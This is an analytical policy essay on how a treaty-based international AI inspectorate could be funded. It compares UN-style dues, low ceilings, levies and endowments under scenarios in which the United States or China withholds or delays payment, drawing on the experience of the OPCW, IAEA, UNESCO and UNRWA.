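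For more than a decade, China prevented the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued, and in 2022 Beijing gave the inspectors access. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors. An AI inspectorate would have little to threaten American laboratories with, since they can get most of their capital, customers and computing power at home.

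The treaty could limit this exposure by counting companies' fees towards their own government's dues. If American companies paid $88 million, the US government would owe nothing, and if they paid $60 million, it would owe the remaining $28 million. Washington could still stop no more than 22 percent of the budget. As with a levy paid directly to the inspectorate, Congress wouldn't have to appropriate the companies' money every year.

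This would also protect the inspectorate's income if the treaty succeeded in reducing large training runs. The OPCW lost its fee income once the weapons were destroyed, but here a government would owe more as its companies' fees fell. Any fee that a company failed to pay would become its government's debt and count towards the arrears at which the government loses its vote.

China would have reason to object. If Chinese companies covered their government's full $80 million, they would pay about four and a half times as much per unit of computing power as American companies. The government could avoid that by charging them less and paying the rest itself, but that part would probably arrive in October.

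## Whether an inspectorate should be insulated from its funders

Escrow, endowments and direct fees can make it harder for a government to cut off an inspectorate's money. That may be undesirable, because elected governments restrain unelected bodies partly by controlling their budgets.

An inspectorate must sometimes report a violation by one of its largest funders, which can then punish it by withholding money. Advocates of insulation argue that inspectors who expect this will soften or delay their reports, so no funder should have that power. Palme wanted a lower ceiling on dues for a similar reason. Even fearless inspectors would benefit from secure funding, because losing the money would also stop later inspections. But much of the argument depends on the claim that the threat changes what inspectors report, and that claim has the least evidence.

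### Inspectors who displeased a government

The most serious violations would probably happen in the United States or China. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have rarely had to accuse their largest funders, but have sometimes displeased them.

In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. This undercut part of the American case for invading Iraq. Four months later the IAEA's board, on which the United States sits, agreed to the large increase in the verification budget. The United States later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but dropped its objection in 2005.

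In 2002 American officials accused José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, of mismanagement and reportedly threatened to stop paying American dues if he stayed. Bustani said they wanted to keep him from bringing Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have complicated the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

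Russia had less success with the OPCW. It opposed a budget that funded a team to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, its ally. Members approved the budget by 106 votes to 19 in November 2019, and the team blamed the Syrian air force the following April. Russia paid less than 3 percent of the budget, so the OPCW risked little of its funding by defying it.

Annoying Washington would be riskier for an AI inspectorate. In The Jerusalem Post's *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?* (2026), the commentator Asher Fredman quotes a State Department plan to stop funding organizations that "act contrary to America's interests or that erode our sovereignty". A finding against an American laboratory could arguably meet both criteria.

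Suppose the model inspectorate's director thinks publishing such a finding would raise the chance of losing a year's American dues by 25 percentage points. The expected loss is $22 million, more than the combined annual pay of 100 inspectors at treaty-body salaries. A director who cared only about the inspectorate's other work might hesitate to publish.

It is hard to observe whether directors hesitate to contradict large payers, because an unwritten report leaves little trace. Chen has described how UN officials trim their budget requests to suit those payers, but that concerns spending, not findings. ElBaradei's statement on Iraq is evidence that an inspector will sometimes contradict the largest payer.

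### Research on money and autonomy

Political scientists have studied how funding affects international secretariats, though mostly in aid and development. The broadest statistical study, Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), compared 53 organizations using performance ratings from the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments. Lall also surveyed the organizations' heads and collected financial data to score how independent each organization was from governments in practice, on a scale from 0 to 6.

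Organizations that were more independent in practice performed better. Each additional point of independence was associated with a performance score about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relationship was statistically significant for four of the five governments' ratings. Formal independence had no significant relationship with performance.

Money accounts for only two of the six points: the share of contributions that comes from outside governments, and the share of income that the organization earns itself. The other four cover who sets the agenda and how members vote. An endowment that paid for half of a budget would raise the score by half a point, for a predicted gain of about 0.055. Even that gain assumes that money matters as much as the other items, and the regressions don't separate them.

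The performance ratings also come from donor governments and don't measure whether an organization tells the truth about a donor. Successful organizations may earn more independence, which would reverse cause and effect. Lall tested for this using the technical complexity of each organization's work. The result still favored independence, but he advises caution because nobody can verify that complexity doesn't affect performance directly.

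Lall's case studies complicate the argument for insulation. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has strong formal independence but relies heavily on member states for money. From 1980 rich countries reduced, delayed and withheld their contributions because they didn't want to meet developing countries' demands for more aid. Lall finds that the FAO retreated to tasks that posed little threat to anyone's interests, such as compiling data and writing voluntary guidelines.

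Organizations don't always obey the donors they depend on. The World Food Programme is funded entirely by voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, yet during the Cold War it pushed through projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam despite informal opposition from the United States, its largest donor. Lall argues that organizations stay independent mainly by having outside allies and by doing work too technical for governments to second-guess. An AI inspectorate's work would be highly technical, but the United States and China could ask engineers at their own laboratories to explain it.

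The finding about independence on paper does not necessarily count against relying on treaty clauses to protect the inspectorate. For money, Lall's formal measure covers only whether the rules allow outside income, while his practical measure is based on how much of it arrives. An endowment that paid out every year would therefore improve the practical score.

*How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations* (Ege and Bauer, 2017) used financial and staffing data from 15 UN agencies over time. Agencies hired more people as voluntary contributions grew, but those that depended more heavily on such contributions had a smaller share of permanent staff in later years. An inspector on a short contract might well be more reluctant to offend a donor, though the study didn't test this.

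Erin Graham, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, reports in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (2024) that donors specified how the UN could use 61 percent of its $60 billion in total funding in 2021. Rule changes that began in the 1960s gradually moved control of this money from governing bodies to individual donors. Governments can therefore steer an organization without withholding money.

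The closest research on withheld dues concerns UNESCO after the United States stopped paying in 2011. Ronny Patz and Klaus Goetz, in their chapter *UNESCO*, found that budgeting stayed highly routine despite the crisis. Officials kept the organization running but had limited influence over what the money was for. Eckhard, Patz and Schmidt traced UNESCO's reforms from 2011 to 2013 and found that a budget crisis could push a secretariat into a major attempt at reform.

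None of these studies separates the effect of withholding dues from that of other kinds of pressure. The UNESCO research covers a single crisis, in which the United States was objecting to a new member, not to anything UNESCO had reported. A better test would compare what several inspectorates published about a government before and after it withheld dues, but there may be too few cases to do this.

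### The case for letting governments withhold money

Legislatures have good reason to keep control of an inspectorate's funding. Inspectors would enter private companies and examine some of their most valuable secrets, and voters could not remove them. Some scholars also argue that international officials use their independence to expand their own budgets and influence. Lall thinks governments that put national interests first do more damage than self-interested officials, but his evidence comes mostly from organizations without an inspector's powers.

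The UN's largest funders can't control its spending through ordinary votes. According to Schaefer, the 129 members with the smallest bills could form the two-thirds majority needed to pass a budget, though in 2022 they owed less than 1 percent of the combined regular and peacekeeping budgets. He argues that fear of the United States not paying has been the main check on such a majority. Consensus budgeting, in use since 1986, depends partly on the same fear.

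Withholding has also produced useful reforms of the kind a well-run inspectorate would want. In the 1990s the United States held back money until the UN created the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which works much like an inspector general. The Helms-Biden law led the International Labour Organization, the WHO and the FAO to set up independent oversight offices.

Schaefer thinks financial pressure works when a government wants something specific and negotiates for it. Between 2017 and 2022, the United States built up about $900 million in peacekeeping arrears but gained little by withholding the money, which he blames partly on haphazard negotiations.

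Grossi, who runs an inspectorate that was short of cash in 2026, has some sympathy for this view. In August 2026 he said of American withholding from the UN, "I would say I don't find it illogical", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. He explained that the United States pays 22 to 25 percent and doesn't like the way the institution is going. But he added that governments have an obligation to pay their dues. He was running for UN secretary-general at the time, and the United States can veto any candidate, so he had reason to be tactful.

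Grossi also said that other large contributors privately agree with much of the American criticism, and that none of them has offered to cover the American share. If he is right, an inspectorate couldn't count on its other rich members to make up the money if the United States was unhappy with it and stopped paying.

The Global Governance Institute's *Reforming the UN during a financial crisis* (2025) argues from UNESCO's experience that structural reforms tend to fail during a cash crisis because secretariats and governments don't coordinate. In 2025 the UN saved money mostly by leaving jobs vacant, cutting travel and consultants, and closing buildings. An organization that saves by leaving jobs vacant loses whoever happens to leave, including people it needs.

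The most serious objection to insulation is that both governments may refuse to join a body they can't restrain. Powerful states look for ways to control the institutions they pay for. In *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, Graham finds that wealthy states use weighted votes at climate funds linked to development banks. At UN climate funds, where equal votes are the norm, they sought rules that let them specify how their money is used. If an AI treaty took away their power to withhold funding, Washington and Beijing would probably ask for something in return, such as more control over the budget or senior appointments.

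The United States and China would still have other ways to restrain the inspectorate. Either could leave the treaty after giving notice, or refuse access to its data centers and accept the consequences. Each would also gain from insulation, because an inspectorate that China couldn't punish would be more useful to the United States, and vice versa. As with an endowment, the best time to agree on insulation is at the founding, because, as Lall points out, governments tend to favor common goals when they create an organization and national interests once it is running.

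### When a well-funded inspectorate goes wrong

Secure funding can protect bad managers. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which handles international patent applications, gets more than 90 percent of its income from fees. In 2012 American legislators learned that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea and Iran. The United States later withheld part of its dues over protection for whistleblowers, but American dues were well under 1 percent of WIPO's income. Members reappointed the director general in 2014, and he served his full second term.

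Suppose the model inspectorate wastes 10 percent of its budget, or $40 million a year. If members can't cut its funding for five years, the waste costs them $200 million. The United States could respond sooner by withholding its contribution, but that would remove $88 million a year, more than twice the amount wasted. The director would choose what to cut, and might cancel inspections before cutting the waste.

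Withholding dues works even worse against false reports. If the inspectorate wrongly cleared a Chinese data center, an American refusal to pay would leave it with less money to inspect China. If it wrongly accused an American laboratory, Washington would have good reason to complain, but a guilty government would make the same complaint. If nine out of ten accusations were correct, a government that withheld its dues after every accusation would punish the inspectorate for nine correct reports for each false one.

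Insulation doesn't solve this problem either. A dishonest director with five years' money in the bank may feel quite safe.

### Checks that leave the money alone

Outside auditors can look for waste without threatening the whole budget. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026), which examines organizations across the UN system, reviewed UNESCO and found that weak internal controls and poor performance monitoring were still undermining a reform of its field offices. The unit can only make recommendations, but an AI treaty could give its auditor more power. If the inspectorate left a serious problem unresolved for a year, the disputed money would move into the reserve until the auditor was satisfied. No government would get any of it back, so none would profit from an accusation of waste. The auditor shouldn't come from the United States or China.

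To test whether findings were true, which an audit of the accounts wouldn't show, a second technical team could repeat some of the checks without knowing the first team's results. The IAEA does something similar when it sends samples to laboratories in different countries. If the teams disagreed, members should see both reports. Members should also be able to dismiss a director for falsifying a finding, but only after an independent panel had examined the evidence. Bustani had no such hearing before members voted to remove him.

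Governments could review the inspection budget every five years instead of every year. If they couldn't agree on a new budget, the old one would renew automatically, adjusted for inflation and workload. A serious audit finding should bring the review forward, because five years is too long to tolerate bad management. A review after two years would reduce the waste in the earlier example from $200 million to $80 million.

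A narrower option is to protect only the money for inspections. Suppose inspections take $240 million of the $400 million budget, and members pay for them through escrow or an endowment. Members would keep yearly control over the other $160 million, which pays for conferences, research and most of headquarters. If the United States withheld its share of that $160 million, the inspectorate would lose $35.2 million, or 8.8 percent of its budget. If China did too, the loss would be $67.2 million.

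This seems the best compromise, because legislatures could still object to how headquarters spends money without putting inspections at risk. But the treaty would need to define inspection costs broadly. Inspectors depend on payroll staff, lawyers and secure computers, so a government that could stop paying for those could still stop inspections. The outside auditor should decide which costs qualify, so that the definition doesn't expand to protect all of headquarters.

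## Four funding designs under the same withholding scenarios

Each of the four designs below gives the model inspectorate $400 million a year when everyone pays, but the designs differ widely in how much of that money the United States and China can stop. A real treaty would combine several of them.

| $ million a year | A: UN-style dues | B: Low ceilings | C: Levy and dues | D: Endowment and dues |
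|---|---|---|---|---|
| American dues | 88 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| Chinese dues | 80 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Other members' dues | 232 | 320 | 116 | 192 |
| Levy collected by Washington | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Levy collected by other governments | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Endowment income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Reserve (one-off) | 29 | 200 | 29 | 120 |

Design B caps each member's dues at 10 percent of the total. In Design C, governments collect a levy and pass it on to the inspectorate. The United States collects four fifths of the levy and, for simplicity, China collects none. Design D draws 4 percent a year from a $4 billion endowment. Members still owe $240 million in dues, and no member owes more than 10 percent of that amount.

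### The scenarios

In the first scenario, the United States pays no dues for two years. This is more severe than its recent withholding from the UN, which it paid nothing in 2025 but most of a billion dollars in 2026, and less severe than its withholding from UNESCO, which it didn't pay for seven years.

In the second scenario, China pays each year's dues in full at the end of November, eleven months late. That is only a month later than its final UN payment for 2025, and Firstpost's *What US and China's late payments mean for the UN* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that China's payments have arrived later each year.

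In the third scenario, neither government pays any dues for two years. In the last, only the United States withholds its dues, but it also blocks the levy and freezes all of the inspectorate's savings. This is the worst case because it assumes that all of the savings are held where the United States can freeze them.

For simplicity, the scenarios assume that the inspectorate spends $33.3 million a month and that all other income arrives evenly through the year. Many UN members do pay in instalments, according to The Spokesman-Review.

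### How long the money lasts

Each cell in the table divides the reserve by the monthly gap, both in millions of dollars, to give the number of months the reserve would last. The percentage is the share of the budget that the remaining income would pay for once the reserve runs out.

| Scenario | A: UN-style dues | B: Low ceilings | C: Levy and dues | D: Endowment and dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
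| Washington pays no dues | 29 ÷ 7.33 = 4 months, then 78% | 200 ÷ 3.33 = 60 months, then 90% | 29 ÷ 3.67 = 8 months, then 89% | 120 ÷ 2 = 60 months, then 94% |
| Beijing pays 11 months late | 29 ÷ 6.67 = 4 months, then $44 million short by November | Covered | 29 ÷ 3.33 = 9 months, then $8 million short by November | Covered |
| Neither pays dues | 29 ÷ 14 = 2 months, then 58% | 200 ÷ 6.67 = 30 months, then 80% | 29 ÷ 7 = 4 months, then 79% | 120 ÷ 4 = 30 months, then 88% |
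| Washington also blocks the levy and freezes all savings | 78% at once | 90% at once | 49% at once | 54% at once |

If neither government pays, the inspectorate with UN-style dues runs out of cash in early March of the first year. It gets through both years with $40 million to spare under low ceilings (B) and $24 million to spare with an endowment (D).

Under the levy design, Washington could stop $204 million, or 51 percent of the budget, by withholding $44 million in dues and $160 million in levy receipts. Even if Washington left the reserve alone, the reserve would last less than two months. The design looks reasonably safe if Washington withholds only its dues.

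An endowment gives the best results in every scenario except the freeze, where it does almost as badly as the levy. In the freeze, the inspectorate would lose $160 million of investment income and $24 million in dues. If four countries each held a quarter of the endowment and only the American quarter was frozen, the total loss would be $64 million, and the remaining income would cover 84 percent of the budget.

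### What stops first

An inspectorate with 80 percent of its budget would probably carry out much less than 80 percent of its inspections, because it is easier to cancel a trip than to stop paying staff. For example, the OPCW's December pause applies to every division, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* reports that the director-general also warned that, unless overdue payments arrived very soon, planned operations would stop from 1 January so that the organization could meet its financial obligations. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* lists travel, logistics, security and equipment among the costs at risk. Without money for these, the OPCW might have to interrupt its work in Syria and Ukraine, and it could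 not respond to a new emergency.

Suppose 70 percent of the model inspectorate's budget goes to salaries, rent and contracts that it can't end quickly. That leaves $120 million for everything else, including travel to data centers. If neither government pays and the reserve is gone, the $80 million shortfall under B would cut that money by two thirds, and the $48 million shortfall under D would cut it by two fifths. Under A, the shortfall would be $168 million, so the inspectorate would have none of that money left and would still be $48 million short on its fixed bills.

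Some organizations cut staff costs instead. The World Trade Organization planned to cut spending by about 10 percent, partly through a hiring freeze and fewer short-term staff, after the United States fell into arrears and more members paid late, according to The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*. An inspectorate could do the same at headquarters, but only if it started early enough. A 30-month reserve would give it time to let contracts expire while inspections continued, whereas a two-month reserve would leave it little choice about what to cut.

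### A fixed order of cuts

The treaty could specify in advance what the inspectorate cuts first. Suppose inspections cost $240 million a year, the support inspectors can't work without costs $80 million, and conferences, research and the rest of headquarters cost another $80 million. The inspectorate would cut all of that last $80 million before cutting any inspections. If it lost more than that, the share of inspections it could still afford would be its remaining budget divided by $320 million.

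| Share of inspections funded after the reserve is gone | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays dues, everything cut equally | 58% | 80% | 79% | 88% |
| Neither pays dues, inspections cut last | 73% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Washington blocks and freezes, everything cut equally | 78% | 90% | 49% | 54% |
| Washington blocks and freezes, inspections cut last | 98% | 100% | 61% | 68% |

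With low ceilings, the fixed order would save every inspection even if neither the United States nor China ever paid again. But it would do so by cutting research into better methods, which the inspectorate could not neglect for many years.

If the inspectorate also had to cut inspections, it should cut random visits before continuous monitoring. Under Baker's sampling formula, a program designed to catch a violation 90 percent of the time would still catch it 74 percent of the time with 58 percent of the samples. Detection falls more slowly than spending because each extra sample adds less than the one before. Cutting a camera network does more damage, because if nobody watches a data center for a month, inspectors may have to count all its chips again before they can trust the record.

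The inspectorate could first make visits to small sites with clean records less frequent. It would cut cameras, chip registers, the staff who review planned training runs and a small budget for challenge inspections last. It should not cut visits to the country that stopped paying before visits elsewhere, because a government could then reduce inspections of its own sites by withholding its dues.

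Fixing the order of cuts in the treaty would also make it harder for a large payer to target one investigation, as China and Russia have done with some UN human rights inquiries. If a council chose the cuts during a cash crisis, a government could offer to pay if the council dropped an awkward inspection.

But members would disagree about the order of cuts. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) recognized international cooperation and assistance as "a core operational activity". Countries with no large data centers might want technical help from an AI inspectorate more than inspections, and would object if that help were cut first. A separate budget for assistance would avoid some of this disagreement.

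A government can also use a published order to work out what it can stop by withholding a given sum. Under the treaty, the inspectorate could publish the categories but keep its choice of sites secret, so that nobody outside the inspectorate would know which visits had been cancelled.

### Whether other members would fill the gap

Other governments have sometimes replaced American money, most successfully at UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In January 2018 the United States cut its voluntary contributions to UNRWA by about $300 million, and the agency faced a total gap of $446 million for the year. Donors pledged nearly $100 million at a conference in March (MPR News, *U.N. gets $100M in new funds for Palestinian aid after U.S. cuts*, 2018). Pledges between March and May came to more than $200 million, but the agency was still over $250 million short (United Nations, *20 Donors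 Announce Contributions at Pledging Conference to Bridge Severe Funding Gap*). Donors pledged a further $118 million in September (United Nations, 2018).

By November, UNRWA was only $21 million short, according to the Associated Press's *US cuts in Palestinian refugee aid mitigated by new pledges*. The Algemeiner's *UN Palestinian Aid Agency Narrows Funding Gap After Trump Exit* (2018) reports that the European Union had become the largest donor and that four Gulf states had given a total of $200 million. UNRWA later said it had closed the gap and that 40 countries and institutions had increased their funding.

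That gap was more than two and a half times the $168 million that the United States and China together would owe the model inspectorate under UN-style dues. But closing it took most of a year, and design A's reserve would have run out around the time of the March conference. Some of the new money also didn't last. The United Arab Emirates gave UNRWA more than $50 million in 2018 and again in 2019, then about $1 million in 2020.

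UNESCO raised less, but it is a closer comparison because the missing money was dues. When the United States stopped paying in 2011, UNESCO was $65 million short for that year and faced a further gap of 22 percent in its $653 million budget for 2012 and 2013, according to UNESCO (2011). JTA's *Financially strapped UNESCO to postpone programs* (2011) reports that UNESCO covered the first gap by suspending programs, which was expected to save $35 million, and by using $30 million of its operational funds. Its director-general also asked members to raise the reserve fund from $30 million to $65 million, according to Devex's *UNESCO Struggles to Address Major Funding Shortfall*.

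UNESCO set up an emergency fund for its core work. A $5 million gift from Turkey brought the amount paid in to $25.2 million, with another $20 million pledged, according to ReliefWeb's *Turkey announces $5 million donation to UNESCO*. By October 2012, UNESCO had pledges of about $70 million to offset roughly $144 million in withheld American dues, Erlanger (2012) reported in the New York Times. The $144 million equals 22 percent of the two-year budget, so it probably includes dues for 2013. If so, other donors had promised to replace about half of two years of American dues. Norway and Saudi Arabia supplied most of the replacement money.

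Members also paid UNESCO early. By the end of January 2012 it had received $88.4 million of that year's dues, compared with $21 million at the same point in 2010, according to a critical commentary at Israel National News. Early payment brings in no extra money over the year, but it could make the model inspectorate's cash last much longer. Under UN-style dues, if neither the United States nor China paid and every other member paid in full in January, the cash would last until late August instead of early March.

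Replacement money is less useful when it comes with conditions. In November 2026 the OPCW received €1.4 million from Germany for its work in Syria (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). Spain gave €350,000, according to El Balad. Together the gifts equal about 8 percent of the missing dues, and neither could cover general expenses because both were for specific purposes.

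An AI treaty could avoid a search for donors by raising the other members' dues automatically. WHO members agreed to a 20 percent increase in 2025, when the United States was leaving. If neither the United States nor China paid the model inspectorate, the same increase would bring the share of its budget covered to 70 percent in A, 96 percent in B and 98 percent in D. Raising dues wouldn't always be enough. Even after the WHO raised dues and cut its budget, it was about $1 billion short for 2026 and 2027, Tedros told members in November 2025.

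Filling the whole gap would cost the other members $400 million a year in both A and B. In B they already pay $320 million, so they would have to raise another 25 percent, whereas in A they would have to raise another 72 percent after a government had stopped paying.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

Design D is Design B at three fifths of its size, with an endowment paying for the rest. Both have the same ceilings and a reserve of half a year's income from dues, so both reserves last 30 months. D therefore does at least as well as B unless there is a problem with the endowment, but even a fairly small one could make D do worse.

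| Assumption | Value used | Ranking changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly draw from the endowment | 4 percent | Below 3.2 percent, B covers more than D if neither government pays |
| Share of the endowment Washington freezes | 100 percent | Below 10 percent, D covers more than B; above 40 percent, D covers less than A |
| Share of the levy Washington collects | 80 percent | Below 22 percent, Washington can stop less money in C than in A |

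A draw of 3.2 percent is plausible, since the Crop Trust drew 3.31 percent in 2025. A 20 percent fall in the endowment's value would eventually have the same effect as the lower draw. The freeze matters more than either. If the endowment were split equally among four countries and Washington could freeze only the quarter held in the United States, D would stay ahead of A but behind B. D would return to first place only if the endowment were split equally among more than ten countries, or if none of it were held in the United States.

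A larger reserve delays spending cuts but doesn't change the final percentages. With a $200 million reserve, an inspectorate funded by UN-style dues could go 27 months without American money before cutting spending, so it would lose nothing over two years. If China stopped paying too, the reserve would last 14 months, and spending would then fall to the same 58 percent as before.

The timing of other members' payments changes the dates but not the order. For B, nonpayment by those members would be more serious than late payment, because they provide four fifths of its budget. If they refused the higher bills that come with a 10 percent ceiling and paid only what they would owe under UN-style dues, B would also cover just 58 percent of the budget once its reserve ran out.

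In a seven-year dispute like the one at UNESCO, even the larger reserves would run out. If only the United States withheld its dues, they would last 60 months, after which B would have 90 percent of its budget and D 94 percent.

### What the two governments would have to agree to at ratification

The table gives the first year's bill, assuming members fill the reserve at once and divide the endowment's capital on the UN scale.

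| First-year cost in $ million | United States | China | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: UN-style dues | 94 | 86 | 249 |
| B: Low ceilings | 60 | 60 | 480 |
| C: Levy and dues (excluding the levy) | 50 | 46 | 133 |
| D: Endowment and dues | 916 | 836 | 2,608 |

UN-style dues would be the easiest to negotiate, because governments already know the UN scale and Congress would still decide on the US payment each year. Low ceilings on each country's share would cost the United States and China less, but their allies and trading partners would pay nearly twice as much in the first year and so would have the strongest reason to object.

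The levy requires Congress to pass a tax law and a permanent appropriation that sends the receipts to the inspectorate. Because the United States could shut down half of an inspectorate meant to monitor American laboratories, China would probably dislike this design more than the other three, and American negotiators might like it.

The endowment is a better deal for the United States and China than for the other members. The United States would give $880 million in capital and save $64 million a year compared with its UN-style dues, so it would recover the money in about 14 years, ignoring interest. China's position would be similar. The other members would give $2.3 billion and save $40 million a year, so they would need 58 years to recover theirs. They might reasonably ask the United States and China to supply more of the capital.

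The US Senate might attach conditions to an AI treaty like those it set when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. Senate (1997) barred any payment under the convention, including dues and inspection fees, unless Congress authorized and appropriated the money. It also ordered the government to withhold half of American dues after the first year until the president certified that the OPCW had an independent oversight office. An identical condition would hold back $44 million a year under design A but only $12 million under design D. An AI treaty could avoid the withholding by setting up the office before the first bills went out.

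Another of the Senate's conditions barred the United States from starting new research mainly to improve the OPCW's verification methods unless it had first agreed with the OPCW to share the costs. A similar condition could hurt an AI inspectorate more than the missing dues, because the inspectorate would probably need American help to develop its verification hardware. The negotiators should therefore settle cost-sharing before the treaty reaches the Senate.

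Beijing's terms are harder to predict, because China's legislature doesn't publish a list of conditions like the Senate's. Beijing has objected to the UN's ceiling, but it might accept one that halved its bill. It would be unlikely to put $800 million into an endowment that Washington could freeze.

Members could also start with low ceilings and add an endowment gradually. Each $1 billion of capital would provide $40 million a year and reduce American and Chinese dues by $4 million each. At $4 billion, the inspectorate would reach design D and could move $80 million of its reserve into the endowment. But governments would decide on the later instalments after reading the first inspection reports, and some might no longer want to pay.
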